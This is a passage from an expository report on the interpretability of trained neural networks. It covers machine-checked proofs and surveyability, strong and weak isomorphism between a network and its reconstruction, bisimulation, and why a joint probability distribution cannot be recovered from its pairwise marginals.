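An explicit joint probability distribution would do well on decomposability, because each entry is the probability of one combination of values, whereas a single weight in a network usually has no meaning on its own. Extracting the distribution would therefore be a gain, but if the table has many entries, a reader who can interpret any one of them may still be unable to take in the whole.

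### Knowing that a result is right

Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, ask whether we can know a mathematical fact a priori purely because a computer outputs it. They follow Burge in holding that Appel and Haken could, whose program was "mathematically transparent" to them. At any moment Appel and Haken could in principle have said which arrangement the program was checking and how far it had got, and it checked arrangements the way they would have. Burge contrasts this with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long record of being right would give us good inductive grounds, but not a priori ones, for believing the genius.

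Duede and Davey think trained networks are in the same position as the genius. They imagine a network that classifies graphs (points joined by links) by whether they can be coloured with four colours, and that has never made a mistake in testing. Its output for a new graph would be strong evidence. But we would not know what algorithm it was following, so we could not regard it as having done our reasoning for us.

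Duede and Davey argue that even if we can describe each step of a network just as well, for example as multiplying a weight by a unit's output, we still could not say how the network is evaluating the graph. Mathematical transparency therefore requires that we can both check the steps and recognise them as parts of an argument for the conclusion. This seems to be the right standard, but it makes a priori knowledge from networks hard to get.

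They get around the obstacle by adding a second program:

1. An opaque system outputs a claim together with a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which is precise enough for a computer to check.
2. A proof checker goes through the proof and verifies that it starts from the axioms and that each step follows an accepted rule.
3. The checker is mathematically transparent. At any point someone could say, for example, that it is checking whether inference 15,435 correctly derives B from "A" and "if A then B".
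4. So the people who run the checker know a priori that there is a correct proof of the claim, and hence that the claim is true.

The argument holds even if the proof is far too long for anyone to read and the process that found it is completely opaque, because people's knowledge depends on the checker, which they understand.

Sometimes people can check an opaque system's output without a formal proof. One of Duede and Davey's cases concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three values per dimension, where no three different points add up to zero modulo 3. Researchers had a language model write programs that build such sets, scored the programs, and fed earlier ones back to the model to improve. The process found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check the result. That may understate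 the work, since without a shortcut the mathematician has to check, for each of the 130,816 pairs of points, that the set doesn't contain a third point that brings the sum to zero. But each check is trivial, and finding the set was harder than checking it.

Even with a proof checker, people still have to survey the formal statement, the definitions it uses, and the checker itself. The method helps because these are usually far shorter than the proof. If the formal statement differs from the theorem people had in mind, the checker will certify a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

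We could treat a reconstruction the same way. Suppose a transparent checker verified a proof that some explicit model gives the same output as a trained network for every input. Readers would then be fully justified in accepting the reconstruction, but they would understand the network only if they also understood the reconstruction. The proof of equivalence would not help them do that.

### Computer-checked proofs in 2026

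In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a case close to Duede and Davey's thought experiment, involving the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. By the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof as about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

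*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that Lean's kernel, which does the final checking, verified every logical step. The formal proof is much better checked than the original and even harder to read. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 1,500 days, as long as reading the original at ten pages a day, and nobody understands Lean code that fast. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went through a similar change. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to produce the formal version.

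Axiom's project also tested how well a community of experts can survey a proof together. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, use the classification to study the roles of trust and consensus in a collaboration across generations. The formalization exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, and the team had to find another way to prove one result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The classification theorem survived, so trusting it was not a mistake, but the published proof supported it less well than readers had supposed. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. The classification looks like a good example of why it isn't necessary,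 since the errors in the published proof do not seem to have made it worthless.

A month before Axiom's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration about AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign of new insight, and mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook.

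De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, explain why a proof used to be a reliable sign of understanding. They distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding anything, from intelligible proof, which requires ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use. People used to have to grasp some of the ideas before they could produce an enormously complicated logical proof, so the two went together. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. Their main example is OpenAI's September 2026 answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They accept that the answer's Lean proof establishes certainty, but they were not yet sure that the accompanying manuscript had given mathematicians understanding.

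They also describe the opposite failure, where there is insight but no complete proof. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained about such a theorem by William Thurston. They thought that a major insight with incomplete proofs could block later work instead of inspiring it. Duede's two papers are consistent, because a proof checker can give us a priori knowledge that a theorem is true even if we don't know what makes it true.

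Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people need to understand mathematics to use it, even when they are certain it is correct, because without understanding they can't work out what they need to know. Similarly, someone who has a certified reconstruction of a trained network but does not understand it may not know which questions to ask about the network.

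Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. He notes that the classification was already more than any individual could fully absorb, and says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI system produces, as it does for some human proofs. Nguyen is right that individual surveyability was gone before AI arrived. But those mathematicians would still have to do the slow work of interpretation that the medallists want to protect, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

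### Memory, notation or the object

Limited memory keeps people from checking every step of a long computation, but Susan's case shows that they can also fail to take in the whole for other reasons.

Surveyability also depends on notation. For example, a function might take 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and return 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One short English sentence is enough to describe it, but as a table it has 1,048,576 rows, and a person who read them all might not notice the pattern. A better notation can therefore make the same function surveyable, as Wittgenstein's complaint about *Principia Mathematica* would suggest.

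But this works only for functions with a pattern to exploit. The output column of such a table is a string of 1,048,576 zeros and ones, and each possible string is a different function. There are far fewer short strings than long ones, so in any fixed notation that uses zeros and ones, fewer than one function in 500 has a description at least ten digits shorter than its table. For nearly all functions, then, the difficulty comes from the function itself and cannot be removed by changing the notation.

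Trained networks differ from typical functions because they learn from data with regularities, so some probably have much shorter descriptions, though nobody can tell in advance how short. Even a short description may not be enough for a person to understand the model. The rules of the Game of Life fit in one sentence, but its behaviour is still hard to understand.

Whether tools can do the surveying depends partly on who counts as the knower. Beisbart mentions the view that a person and a machine together may be the relevant agent, and leaves the question open. If the pair counts, the four-colour proof was surveyed from the start, as Teller said. This is little help to a person who has to decide what to do with a network's output and needs to understand something without the machine.

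Teams do better when the object divides into parts that people can use without redoing them. A proof divides into lemmas, and a mathematician who needs someone else's lemma can read a statement of a few lines and ignore the fifty pages that prove it. In 2015 Scientific American described a 350-page overview of the whole classification of finite simple groups. The overview could be that short only because the full proof is made of results that people can state briefly.

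A trained network does not come with lemmas, short statements of what its parts accomplish that can stand in for the details. If we gave each of 1,500 hidden units to a different person, each could report the number their unit produces, but nobody could replace the details of the other units with such statements. To survey the network, a team would first have to find these statements and check each one against the network.

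## Strong and weak isomorphism

To check a reconstruction against a network, we need to decide what counts as a match. We could compare only the outputs of the two systems, or also the states they pass through to produce them.

These two standards can be called "weak isomorphism" and "strong isomorphism". Writers on machine learning opacity have not settled on a meaning for either term, so this report uses working definitions. Two systems are strongly isomorphic if all their states, including hidden ones, match one-to-one in a way that preserves how the states change and what they output. They are weakly isomorphic if their observable behaviour matches, regardless of their hidden states.

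### What an isomorphism preserves

"Isomorphism" comes from the Greek for "equal form". Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, gives the standard algebraic definition. Take a set X with an operation ∗ and a set Y with an operation ⊗. An isomorphism is a function f that pairs each member of X with exactly one member of Y, leaves no member of Y unpaired or paired twice, and satisfies

f(x₁ ∗ x₂) = f(x₁) ⊗ f(x₂)

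for all x₁ and x₂ in X. A function that pairs everything off in this way is a bijection, and the equation makes it preserve structure.

Logarithms are a familiar example. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, the logarithm matches the positive numbers under multiplication with the real numbers under addition. Engineers used this for centuries to multiply numbers by adding lengths on slide rules.

Whether two structures are isomorphic depends on which relations must be preserved. The whole numbers and the fractions can be paired off one to one, so in set theory they are the same size. But no pairing preserves their order, because there is always another fraction between any two fractions, while there is no whole number between 2 and 3. Isaac concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether two structures are isomorphic until someone has specified those relations.

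For a machine that reads symbols one at a time, the natural things to preserve are its starting state, its transitions and its outputs. Write δ(s, a) for the state the machine moves to when it reads symbol a in state s, and λ(s) for its output in state s. A strong isomorphism from machine M to machine N is a bijection f between their states that takes M's starting state to N's and satisfies, for every s and a,

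f(δ_M(s, a)) = δ_N(f(s), a)

λ_M(s) = λ_N(f(s))

If we keep the equations but let f send several states of M to one state of N, we get a homomorphism. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Model* describes the most immediate kind of model as a homomorphic relation between the states of two systems.

### Machines that report parity

Suppose a machine reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is even. Two states are enough, E for even and O for odd. The machine starts in E, switches state when it reads a 1, and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

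Another machine does the same job by counting the 1s modulo 4, which means that it counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and then goes back to 0. It reports "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. Here is how both machines handle the input 10111:

| Symbol read | Two-state machine | Modulo-4 counter | Report of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | E | 0 | even |
| 1 | O | 1 | odd |
| 0 | O | 1 | odd |
| 1 | E | 2 | even |
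| 1 | O | 3 | odd |
| 1 | E | 0 | even |

The machines' reports agree for every input, however long. The map that sends states 0 and 2 to E, and states 1 and 3 to O, preserves the starting states and the outputs. It also preserves the transitions, because adding one to a count always changes its parity. The machines are therefore always in corresponding states, which makes them weakly isomorphic. They are not strongly isomorphic, because four states cannot be paired one to one with two.

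If we copy the two-state machine and rename its states A and B, the copy is strongly isomorphic to the original, with E paired with A and O with B. The states can have any names, but they must be paired this way, because pairing E with B would match a state that reports "even" with one that reports "odd".

Two machines can also have the same number of states without being strongly isomorphic. For example, a machine that stores the parity and the last symbol it read has four states, like the modulo-4 counter, and gives the same reports. But the counter never changes state when it reads a 0, while the last-symbol machine does if the previous symbol was a 1, and renaming the states cannot remove this difference.

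Someone who sees only the reports can't tell which of these machines is in the box. If they opened it, they might find a record of whether the number of 1s is a multiple of four, or of the last symbol, neither of which shows up in the output.

The same thing happens in neural networks. The small exclusive-or network described earlier has one hidden unit that counts how many inputs are 1 and another that becomes active only when both are. A different network computes the same function as follows:

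g₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

g₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = g₁ + g₂

The counting network has the same hidden state for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), since both contain a single 1. The new network has different hidden states for those two inputs, but the same one for (0, 0) and (1, 1), since the difference is zero for both. The networks give the same output for all four inputs, and each has three hidden states, yet those states cannot be matched one to one so that every input produces matching states in the two networks.

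Glukhov, in *Position*, takes this kind of case to show that a trained model has no built-in identity. Neither internal structure nor behaviour settles whether two trained systems are the same model, because modern architectures can implement one function in structurally different ways, and finite data leave open whether two systems behave alike everywhere. Glukhov concludes that people who treat a model as a stable object rely on some notion of equivalence, which they rarely state.

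In practice a reconstruction usually matches a network only approximately, which complicates even the weak standard. *When Does Closeness in Distribution* (2025) identifies when two models with similar probability distributions must also have similar internal representations and when they need not. A reconstruction could therefore closely match a network's probabilities but have quite different internal representations.

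### Weak and strong equivalence in cognitive science

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained large networks, because they usually have to infer what happens in a person's head from what the person does. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the input and output observed in a laboratory. A strongly equivalent theory also claims to give the algorithm that produces the behaviour. A computer and a schoolchild may both get a sum right, but the computer works in binary and uses operations that are not taught in school, so a program that only adds correctly is at best weakly equivalent to the child.

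Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and 126 for the input 6. Two procedures would explain this:

T₁: (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

T₂: (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + (2n − n)

They agree for every n. Flanagan thought we should probably accept both as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about what the computer does between input and output, since only a computer running T₂ computes 2n. Buller seems right if we want to know how the computer works, but either hypothesis is enough if we only want to predict its answers.

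Buller calls two procedures strongly equivalent if they have the same inputs and outputs, every intermediate state of one has exactly one corresponding state in the other, and the correspondence preserves the steps between states. Read literally, this definition is weaker than strong isomorphism. Every state of the modulo-4 counter has exactly one corresponding state in the two-state machine, and the steps match, so the counter would be strongly equivalent to the two-state machine but not the other way round. Buller presumably wants a relation that holds in both directions, which requires a one-to-one correspondence.

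Buller warns that brains may not use efficient procedures, so the simpler of two weakly equivalent theories may not be the right one. In a 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of up to six digits and then asked whether a further digit had been on it. An efficient search would stop on finding the digit. But each extra item on the list slowed people down by the same amount whether or not the digit was there, which suggests that they went through the whole list every time. Both kinds of search give the same answers, and only the timing distinguishes them.

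Researchers who study a trained network don't need such indirect evidence, because they can record every intermediate number and test directly whether a reconstruction matches the network strongly, at least on the inputs they try. Buller's warning still applies, though. Training reduces loss but usually does little to make the network's procedures tidy, so a reconstruction that is much neater than the network may match it only weakly.

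### Bisimulation and the smallest equivalent machine

Computer scientists use bisimulation to compare the behaviour of two machines step by step, without requiring equal numbers of states. A bisimulation is a set of pairs of states, one from each machine. Paired states must give the same output, and whenever either machine takes a step from a paired state, the other must be able to take the same step from its partner and reach a state paired with the first machine's new state. For the parity machines, the pairs are E with 0, E with 2, O with 1 and O with 3.

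Two machines whose next state is fully determined by the current state and the input are bisimilar exactly when their observable behaviour is the same. Nondeterministic machines can have the same observable behaviour without being bisimilar. Suppose one drinks machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while in another the coin may lead either to a state that offers only tea or to a state that offers only coffee. Both machines have the same possible sequences, coin then tea or coin then coffee. But after the coin, the second machine may be in a state where it cannot serve tea, and the first has no such state, so the two are not bisimilar.

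Isaac uses bisimulation to show that the useful notion of sameness can be looser than isomorphism. In modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, a model is a set of possible worlds, and two bisimilar models satisfy the same sentences even if they have different numbers of worlds. *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman 2021) uses this fact in its learning algorithms, which replace each model of what an agent knows with its smallest bisimilar version and treat bisimilar models as identical.

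A reconstruction that only has to match behaviour can thus be much smaller than the original. Merging the states of the modulo-4 counter that behave alike gives the two-state machine, and any other two-state machine with the same behaviour is identical except for the names of its states. *Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer, 2024) describes a method for finding finite bisimulations of systems with very large or even infinite numbers of states. The method learns from sample states how to sort all the states into classes, then uses an automatic solver to check that the sorting holds for the whole system. It ignores steps at which nothing observable changes.

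How few states a machine can have depends on what it does. For example, a machine that reports whether the number of 1s so far is a multiple of a million needs at least a million states. If it were in the same state after j ones as after k ones, where j is less than k and both are below a million, it would give the same answer in both cases after another 1,000,000 − k ones. But the correct answer would be "yes" if it had first read k ones and "no" if it had first read j. The machine therefore needs a different state for each count from 0 to 999,999.

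### Which parts should match

In 1962 the philosopher Max Black used the term "analogue model" for a model that reproduces the relationships within an original in a new medium, so that its features correspond point by point to those of the original. His examples included hydraulic models of an economy. The economist Bill Phillips had built one around 1950, the MONIAC, in which water running through tubes and tanks represented money moving through the economy.

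Only some features of such a machine, such as the rate of flow through a tube but not the tube's colour, correspond to features of the system it models. The builder chooses these features so that people can watch them, which makes an analogue model easy to follow. The model can still be wrong, and Black held that analogue models supply plausible hypotheses rather than proofs.

It is harder to tell which parts of a computer model should correspond to parts of the target system. This can't be worked out from the machine, because the same computer can run models of almost anything. The corresponding part could be the algorithm, the mathematical form, the symbols or even the hardware. Monte Carlo methods, for example, use random samples to estimate quantities that are hard to calculate. Physicists have used them to study nuclear explosions and statisticians use them to update probabilities, but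 nobody infers from this that explosions and changes in belief work by the same mechanism.

A reconstruction of a trained network could likewise match the network's function from inputs to outputs, the activity of its groups of units, the activity of each unit, or every parameter. Two reconstructions could both be "isomorphic to the network" at different levels, and a reader could learn quite different things from them. Unlike Phillips, the network's developers did not choose its hidden parts so that anyone could watch them.

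### Why a faithful copy keeps its size

A strong isomorphism pairs states one to one, so a strongly isomorphic reconstruction has exactly as many states as the original, even when the original is huge.

The particle-physics network has five layers of 300 hidden units. Even if we record only whether each of these 1,500 units is active, there are 2¹⁵⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10⁴⁵¹. Most of them may never occur, but a strong match has to distinguish all those that do. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* observes that nobody can survey a trained network's weights. Nobody could survey an exact copy either, because it has just as many parameters.

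According to Ratti, a mechanistic model explains a phenomenon by showing how its parts are organised. The more parts the model has, the harder it is for us to grasp their organisation, and the less the model explains. A faithful copy might therefore explain less than a cruder model with fewer parts. Ratti restricts this point to people who want explanations. Someone who only needs a system to sort tumours into classes doesn't need to understand how the system is organised.

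### Isomorphic descriptions can differ in readability

The obvious objection is that people read descriptions, and the number of states is a poor guide to how hard a description is to read. The machine that looks for multiples of a million has at least a million states, but one sentence describes it. Two descriptions can also be isomorphic when only one of them is useful to a person. The numerals MCMXLVII and XXIX translate into 1947 and 29, but they are easier to multiply in the second form because people can work in columns.

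Linear algebra has a more striking example. Suppose that a system has two variables, which change at each step according to

x(new) = 2x + y

y(new) = x + 2y

It is hard to see from these equations where the system will be after ten steps, because each variable keeps feeding into the other. Now describe the same system by the sum u = x + y and the difference v = x − y. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

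u(new) = 3u

v(new) = v

After ten steps, u is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 times as large and v has not changed. Mathematicians call this change of variables diagonalising the system's matrix. The new description is strongly isomorphic to the old one because each pair (x, y) corresponds to exactly one pair (u, v) and the correspondence preserves every step. The new description loses no information, but it lets a reader see what the system does.

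It is just as easy to turn a model that people understand into a strongly isomorphic one that they don't. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a forum post, discusses a well-known diagram by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In it, the season affects the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The post points out that much of a reader's understanding comes from the labels, which the mathematics does not use. If we rename the variables X₁ to X₅, the new model is strongly isomorphic to the old one, but a reader can no longer tell that it has anything to do with rain.

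These examples show that isomorphism does not preserve understanding. A person can understand one description and be baffled by another that matches it state for state. So we cannot infer that a copy of a network is readable just because it is faithful, or unreadable just because it has many states.

Part of the argument from size is still correct. Changing the notation helps only if the system has a pattern to exploit, and most functions have none. Even when there is a pattern, the simpler notation may need a long translation back to the original variables. For example, a symmetric matrix with 1,000 rows has 500,500 independent entries. Diagonalisation leaves only 1,000 numbers on the diagonal, but translating back to the original variables takes another 499,500, so the total is unchanged. Diagonalisation still greatly helps someone who cares only about the new variables, but anyone who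 wants to know what happens to one of the original variables also needs the translation.

The translation was trivial in the two-variable example because people already understand sums and differences. Whether large networks have equally convenient coordinates is an empirical question. Many interpretability researchers bet that networks that perform well on new data have a structure people can understand. If they are right, the readable description will come from finding that structure, which takes work beyond establishing a match.

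### Newman's objection

A structural match may also be almost uninformative. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that any collection of things can be given any structure, provided that there are enough of them, and Russell conceded the point in a letter. For example, we can stipulate that a mug is "followed by" a key, the key by a stamp, the stamp by a coin, and the coin by the mug. The four objects then have the structure of the modulo-4 counter as it reads a string of 1s, but we have learned only that there are four of them.

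Hilary Putnam and John Searle later made a similar argument about computation. According to Egan's *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, they held that every physical system implements every computation, which would make computational explanations of the mind trivial. A comment in the forum thread *Defining causal isomorphism* gives an example. It compares any reversible computation, one whose steps can all be undone, with a program that stores the computation's starting state and then just counts upwards. We can pair each stage of the computation with the stored state and the current count. The pairing is one to one, but the counting program performs none of the computation's steps, so whoever translates a count back into a stage of the computation has to perform them.

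Newman's objection has little force against a strong match between a network and its reconstruction. The definition fixes the inputs, outputs and transitions before anyone looks for a match, and arbitrary objects such as a mug and a key do not make those transitions. The counting program is a more serious problem because it shows that a complicated enough translation can hide the whole computation. A useful reconstruction therefore also needs a translation that is simple enough to understand.

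The objection is more serious for claims that a network's hidden units match features of the world, because people can often choose the features after seeing what the units do. Duede argues that opacity prevents us from checking such a match directly, so we need theoretical or empirical arguments for it.

### Isomorphism as a figure of speech

Isaac thinks that Newman's objection rests on taking the word "isomorphic" too literally. When philosophers say that a map is isomorphic to northern California, they are using mathematics as an allegory. The claim has a formal level, with mathematical standards, and a theoretical level, where it means that the map and the region each have elements, and that relations among the map's elements mirror relations among the region's. Not every feature of the mathematics carries over to the theoretical level. A bijection preserves the number of elements, but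 philosophers who call the map isomorphic to the region don't mean that it has as many points.

On this view, the complaint that isomorphism preserves only the number of things rests on confusing the two levels. Isaac's account works well for maps, where the key and the scale indicate which marks count. It is harder to apply to paintings, where the elements could be brushstrokes, patches of colour or even the thickness of the paint. A network's hidden layers are more like paintings, because they come without a key.

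The allegorical reading does not remove the problem of size, however. A trained network and its reconstruction are both mathematical objects, so a strong isomorphism between them is literal, and the reconstruction has as many states as the network. "Isomorphism" can only be a figure of speech for the relation between the network and the atmosphere it forecasts until someone specifies which parts of the atmosphere correspond to parts of the network.

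## Why a joint distribution cannot be read off its marginals

The marginals of a joint distribution for one or two variables at a time usually leave most of it undetermined, even when all of them are known. They are the obvious small pieces to divide it into, and people can cope with a huge object in small pieces, as mathematicians do with the classification of finite simple groups. Anyone can read a single marginal, because it is a table no bigger than the one for rain and wet pavements.

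### Counting the numbers

If n variables can each be 0 or 1, they have 2ⁿ combinations of values. The joint distribution gives each combination a probability, and the probabilities sum to one, so specifying the distribution takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Rain and wetness need three numbers, while 20 variables need 1,048,575. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 variables and needs about 10²³⁶. Biologists have the same problem with far fewer variables. *Collective behavior of place and non-place neurons in the hippocampal network* (2016) notes that 78 neurons, each active or silent, have about 3 × 10²³ possible states.

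The marginals are much smaller. Each variable needs one number, the probability that it is 1. Each pair needs one more, because the two single-variable marginals already determine everything else in the pair's four-cell table. The total is

n + n(n − 1)/2

which comes to 307,720 for the image. Someone reading one number per second would finish in about 85 hours. But fixing 307,720 numbers leaves nearly all of the 10²³⁶ free to vary.

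Collecting more data does not reveal the full joint distribution, because most combinations of values never appear in any data set. *Modeling High-Dimensional Discrete Data with Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Bengio and Bengio, 1999) uses one data set with 2,000 training examples and 180 binary features, which have about 10⁵⁴ possible combinations.

The number of entries overstates the problem, though. If all 784 pixels were independent, the joint distribution would still have 10²³⁶ entries, but 784 numbers would determine them all. Any network that models such images also has far fewer than 10²³⁶ parameters, so the network itself is a shorter description of the distribution it has learned. But we would like a short description whose parts a person can understand separately.

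### Three coins

The smallest example of the difficulty has three variables. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coins that land independently, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let X₃ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. This is the exclusive-or function again, now as a probability distribution. Here it is next to the distribution of three independent fair coins:

| X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Exclusive-or | Independent coins |
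|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

To find the probability that X₁ is 0 and X₃ is 1, add the second and fourth rows. The exclusive-or column gives 0 + 1/4 = 1/4, and the other gives 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The columns agree in this way for every pair of variables and every pair of values, so all the one- and two-variable marginals are the same. Yet any two variables determine the third in the exclusive-or distribution and give no information about it in the other.

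We can measure the difference with entropy, which is the average of −log₂ p over a distribution's outcomes. It gives our uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Eight outcomes with probability 1/8 each have an entropy of 3 bits, and four outcomes with probability 1/4 each have an entropy of 2 bits. The pairwise marginals therefore leave out one bit, which is the whole relationship between the variables.

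Many other distributions have these marginals too. For any number ε from −1 to 1, we can assign probability (1 + ε)/8 to each combination with an even number of 1s and (1 − ε)/8 to each combination with an odd number, and every pair will still look like two independent fair coins. Setting ε = 1 gives the exclusive-or distribution, ε = 0 gives the independent coins, and ε = −1 reverses the rule, so that X₃ is 1 when the other two match. Someone who had only the pairwise tables could not tell the exclusive-or rule from its reverse.

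Looking at larger groups of variables does not help in general. If 20 fair coins land independently and a 21st variable indicates whether the number of heads is odd, any 20 of the 21 variables look like independent fair coins.

Sometimes the pairs are enough. If X₁, X₂ and X₃ are three copies of one coin, the pairwise tables show that each always equals the others, which settles the joint distribution. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, describes a measure that separates the two cases, called the O-information. It is the difference between two quantities:

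- The total correlation is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is 3 − 1 = 2 bits for the copies and 3 − 2 = 1 bit for exclusive-or.
- The dual total correlation is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that remains about each variable when the others are known. Nothing remains in either case, so it is 1 bit for the copies and 2 bits for exclusive-or.

The O-information is therefore +1 for the copies, where the variables repeat one another, and −1 for exclusive-or, where the information exists only in the combination. But calculating it requires the joint distribution, and Pérez-Reche notes that the data needed to estimate such dependence grow exponentially with the number of variables.

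A reader who hears the exclusive-or rule understands it at once, but nobody could find it by studying the variables in pairs, however carefully.

### Breaking up the joint distribution

Unlike a list of marginals, the chain rule can represent any joint distribution, as a product of conditional distributions, but it doesn't by itself reduce the number of probabilities needed. With n binary variables, the first factor requires one number, the second two, the third four, and the last 2ⁿ⁻¹, because each factor needs a probability for every combination of the earlier variables. The total is again 2ⁿ − 1. For 20 variables, the last factor alone has 524,288 numbers. In the exclusive-or example, the first two factors describe ordinary coin tosses, and only the third contains the dependence between the variables.

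Bengio and Bengio kept the chain rule but replaced its tables with a neural network whose hidden units the factors share. The number of parameters then grows with the square of the number of variables. They tested the network on mushroom data with 22 features, measuring average negative log-likelihood on new cases (lower is better). It scored 31.3, compared with 47.0 for a model that treated the features as independent and 44.7 for a conventional model with separate probability tables. Language models use the chain rule in the same way. The later factors become small enough to store, but only because they are now inside a network, which we had hoped to avoid.

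#### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network shortens the factors by leaving out variables that make no difference. In this diagram, arrows run into each variable from its "parents", and the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents alone. If each of the five variables in Pearl's pavement diagram (season, rain, sprinkler, wet pavement and slipperiness) has two values, the probability tables need 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers, compared with 31 for the full joint distribution. A network of 784 two-valued variables with at most three parents each would need at most 784 × 8 = 6,272 numbers.

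The saving depends on conditional independence. Once we know whether the pavement is wet, also knowing the season does not help us predict whether it is slippery, so we can drop the season from that factor. If a variable depends directly on 20 others, its table has 2²⁰ rows, and the network is no improvement.

We can sometimes avoid such a table by adding variables. Suppose a variable indicates whether an odd number of 20 coins show heads. Instead of giving it 20 parents, we can add running totals like those in the two-state parity machine, which track whether the number of heads so far is odd. Each new running total depends only on the previous one and the next coin. The network then needs 20 numbers for the coins and 19 tables of four numbers for the running totals, or 96 numbers in total. Pérez-Reche concludes more generally that the order of interaction we attribute to a system depends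 partly on which variables we include in the description. Adding variables can therefore make a reconstruction easier to read, but someone has to discover them, and they may not mean anything.

#### Copulas

For continuous variables, statisticians often use copulas, which separate the marginals from the dependence. Write Fᵢ(xᵢ) for the probability that variable i is at most xᵢ. By a theorem of Abe Sklar's, the joint version of this function always has the form

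F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

where C, the copula, is itself a joint distribution, of n variables spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst can therefore study each variable separately and then choose a copula to link them. But C still has n arguments and contains everything that the single-variable marginals leave out. The popular Gaussian copula keeps C manageable by describing it with one correlation per pair, so it misses the continuous version of exclusive-or. Take two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, add them, and drop the whole part of the sum. The result is independent of each number taken alone, and all three correlations are zero, so a Gaussian copula would treat the three as unrelated.

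#### Expansion by order of interaction

We can also write the logarithm of the joint distribution as a sum of terms for single variables, pairs, triples and so on:

log p(x) = constant + Σ φᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ φᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Pérez-Reche defines the statistical order of a distribution as the size of the largest group that the sum needs. The definition requires that no combination has probability zero, so take a softer version of exclusive-or in which X₃ follows the rule 90% of the time. The four combinations that obey the rule have probability 0.225 each, and the other four have 0.025. If we write each variable as s = +1 for tails and s = −1 for heads, then

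log p = constant + 1.10 × s₁s₂s₃

The terms for single variables and pairs are all zero, and stopping at pairs would leave three independent coins.

The full expansion is exact but has as many terms as the original table. Stopping at a low order keeps it short, but the number of terms rises quickly with each further order. The image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, about 80 million triples and about 15.6 billion groups of four. So the method works well only if the higher terms are negligible, or if most of them are zero and we can find the rest.

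### Computing the marginals

Going the other way, from a compact joint distribution to its marginals, can also be hard. Every table in a Bayesian network may be small enough to read, yet nobody may be able to work out the probability that the last variable is 1.

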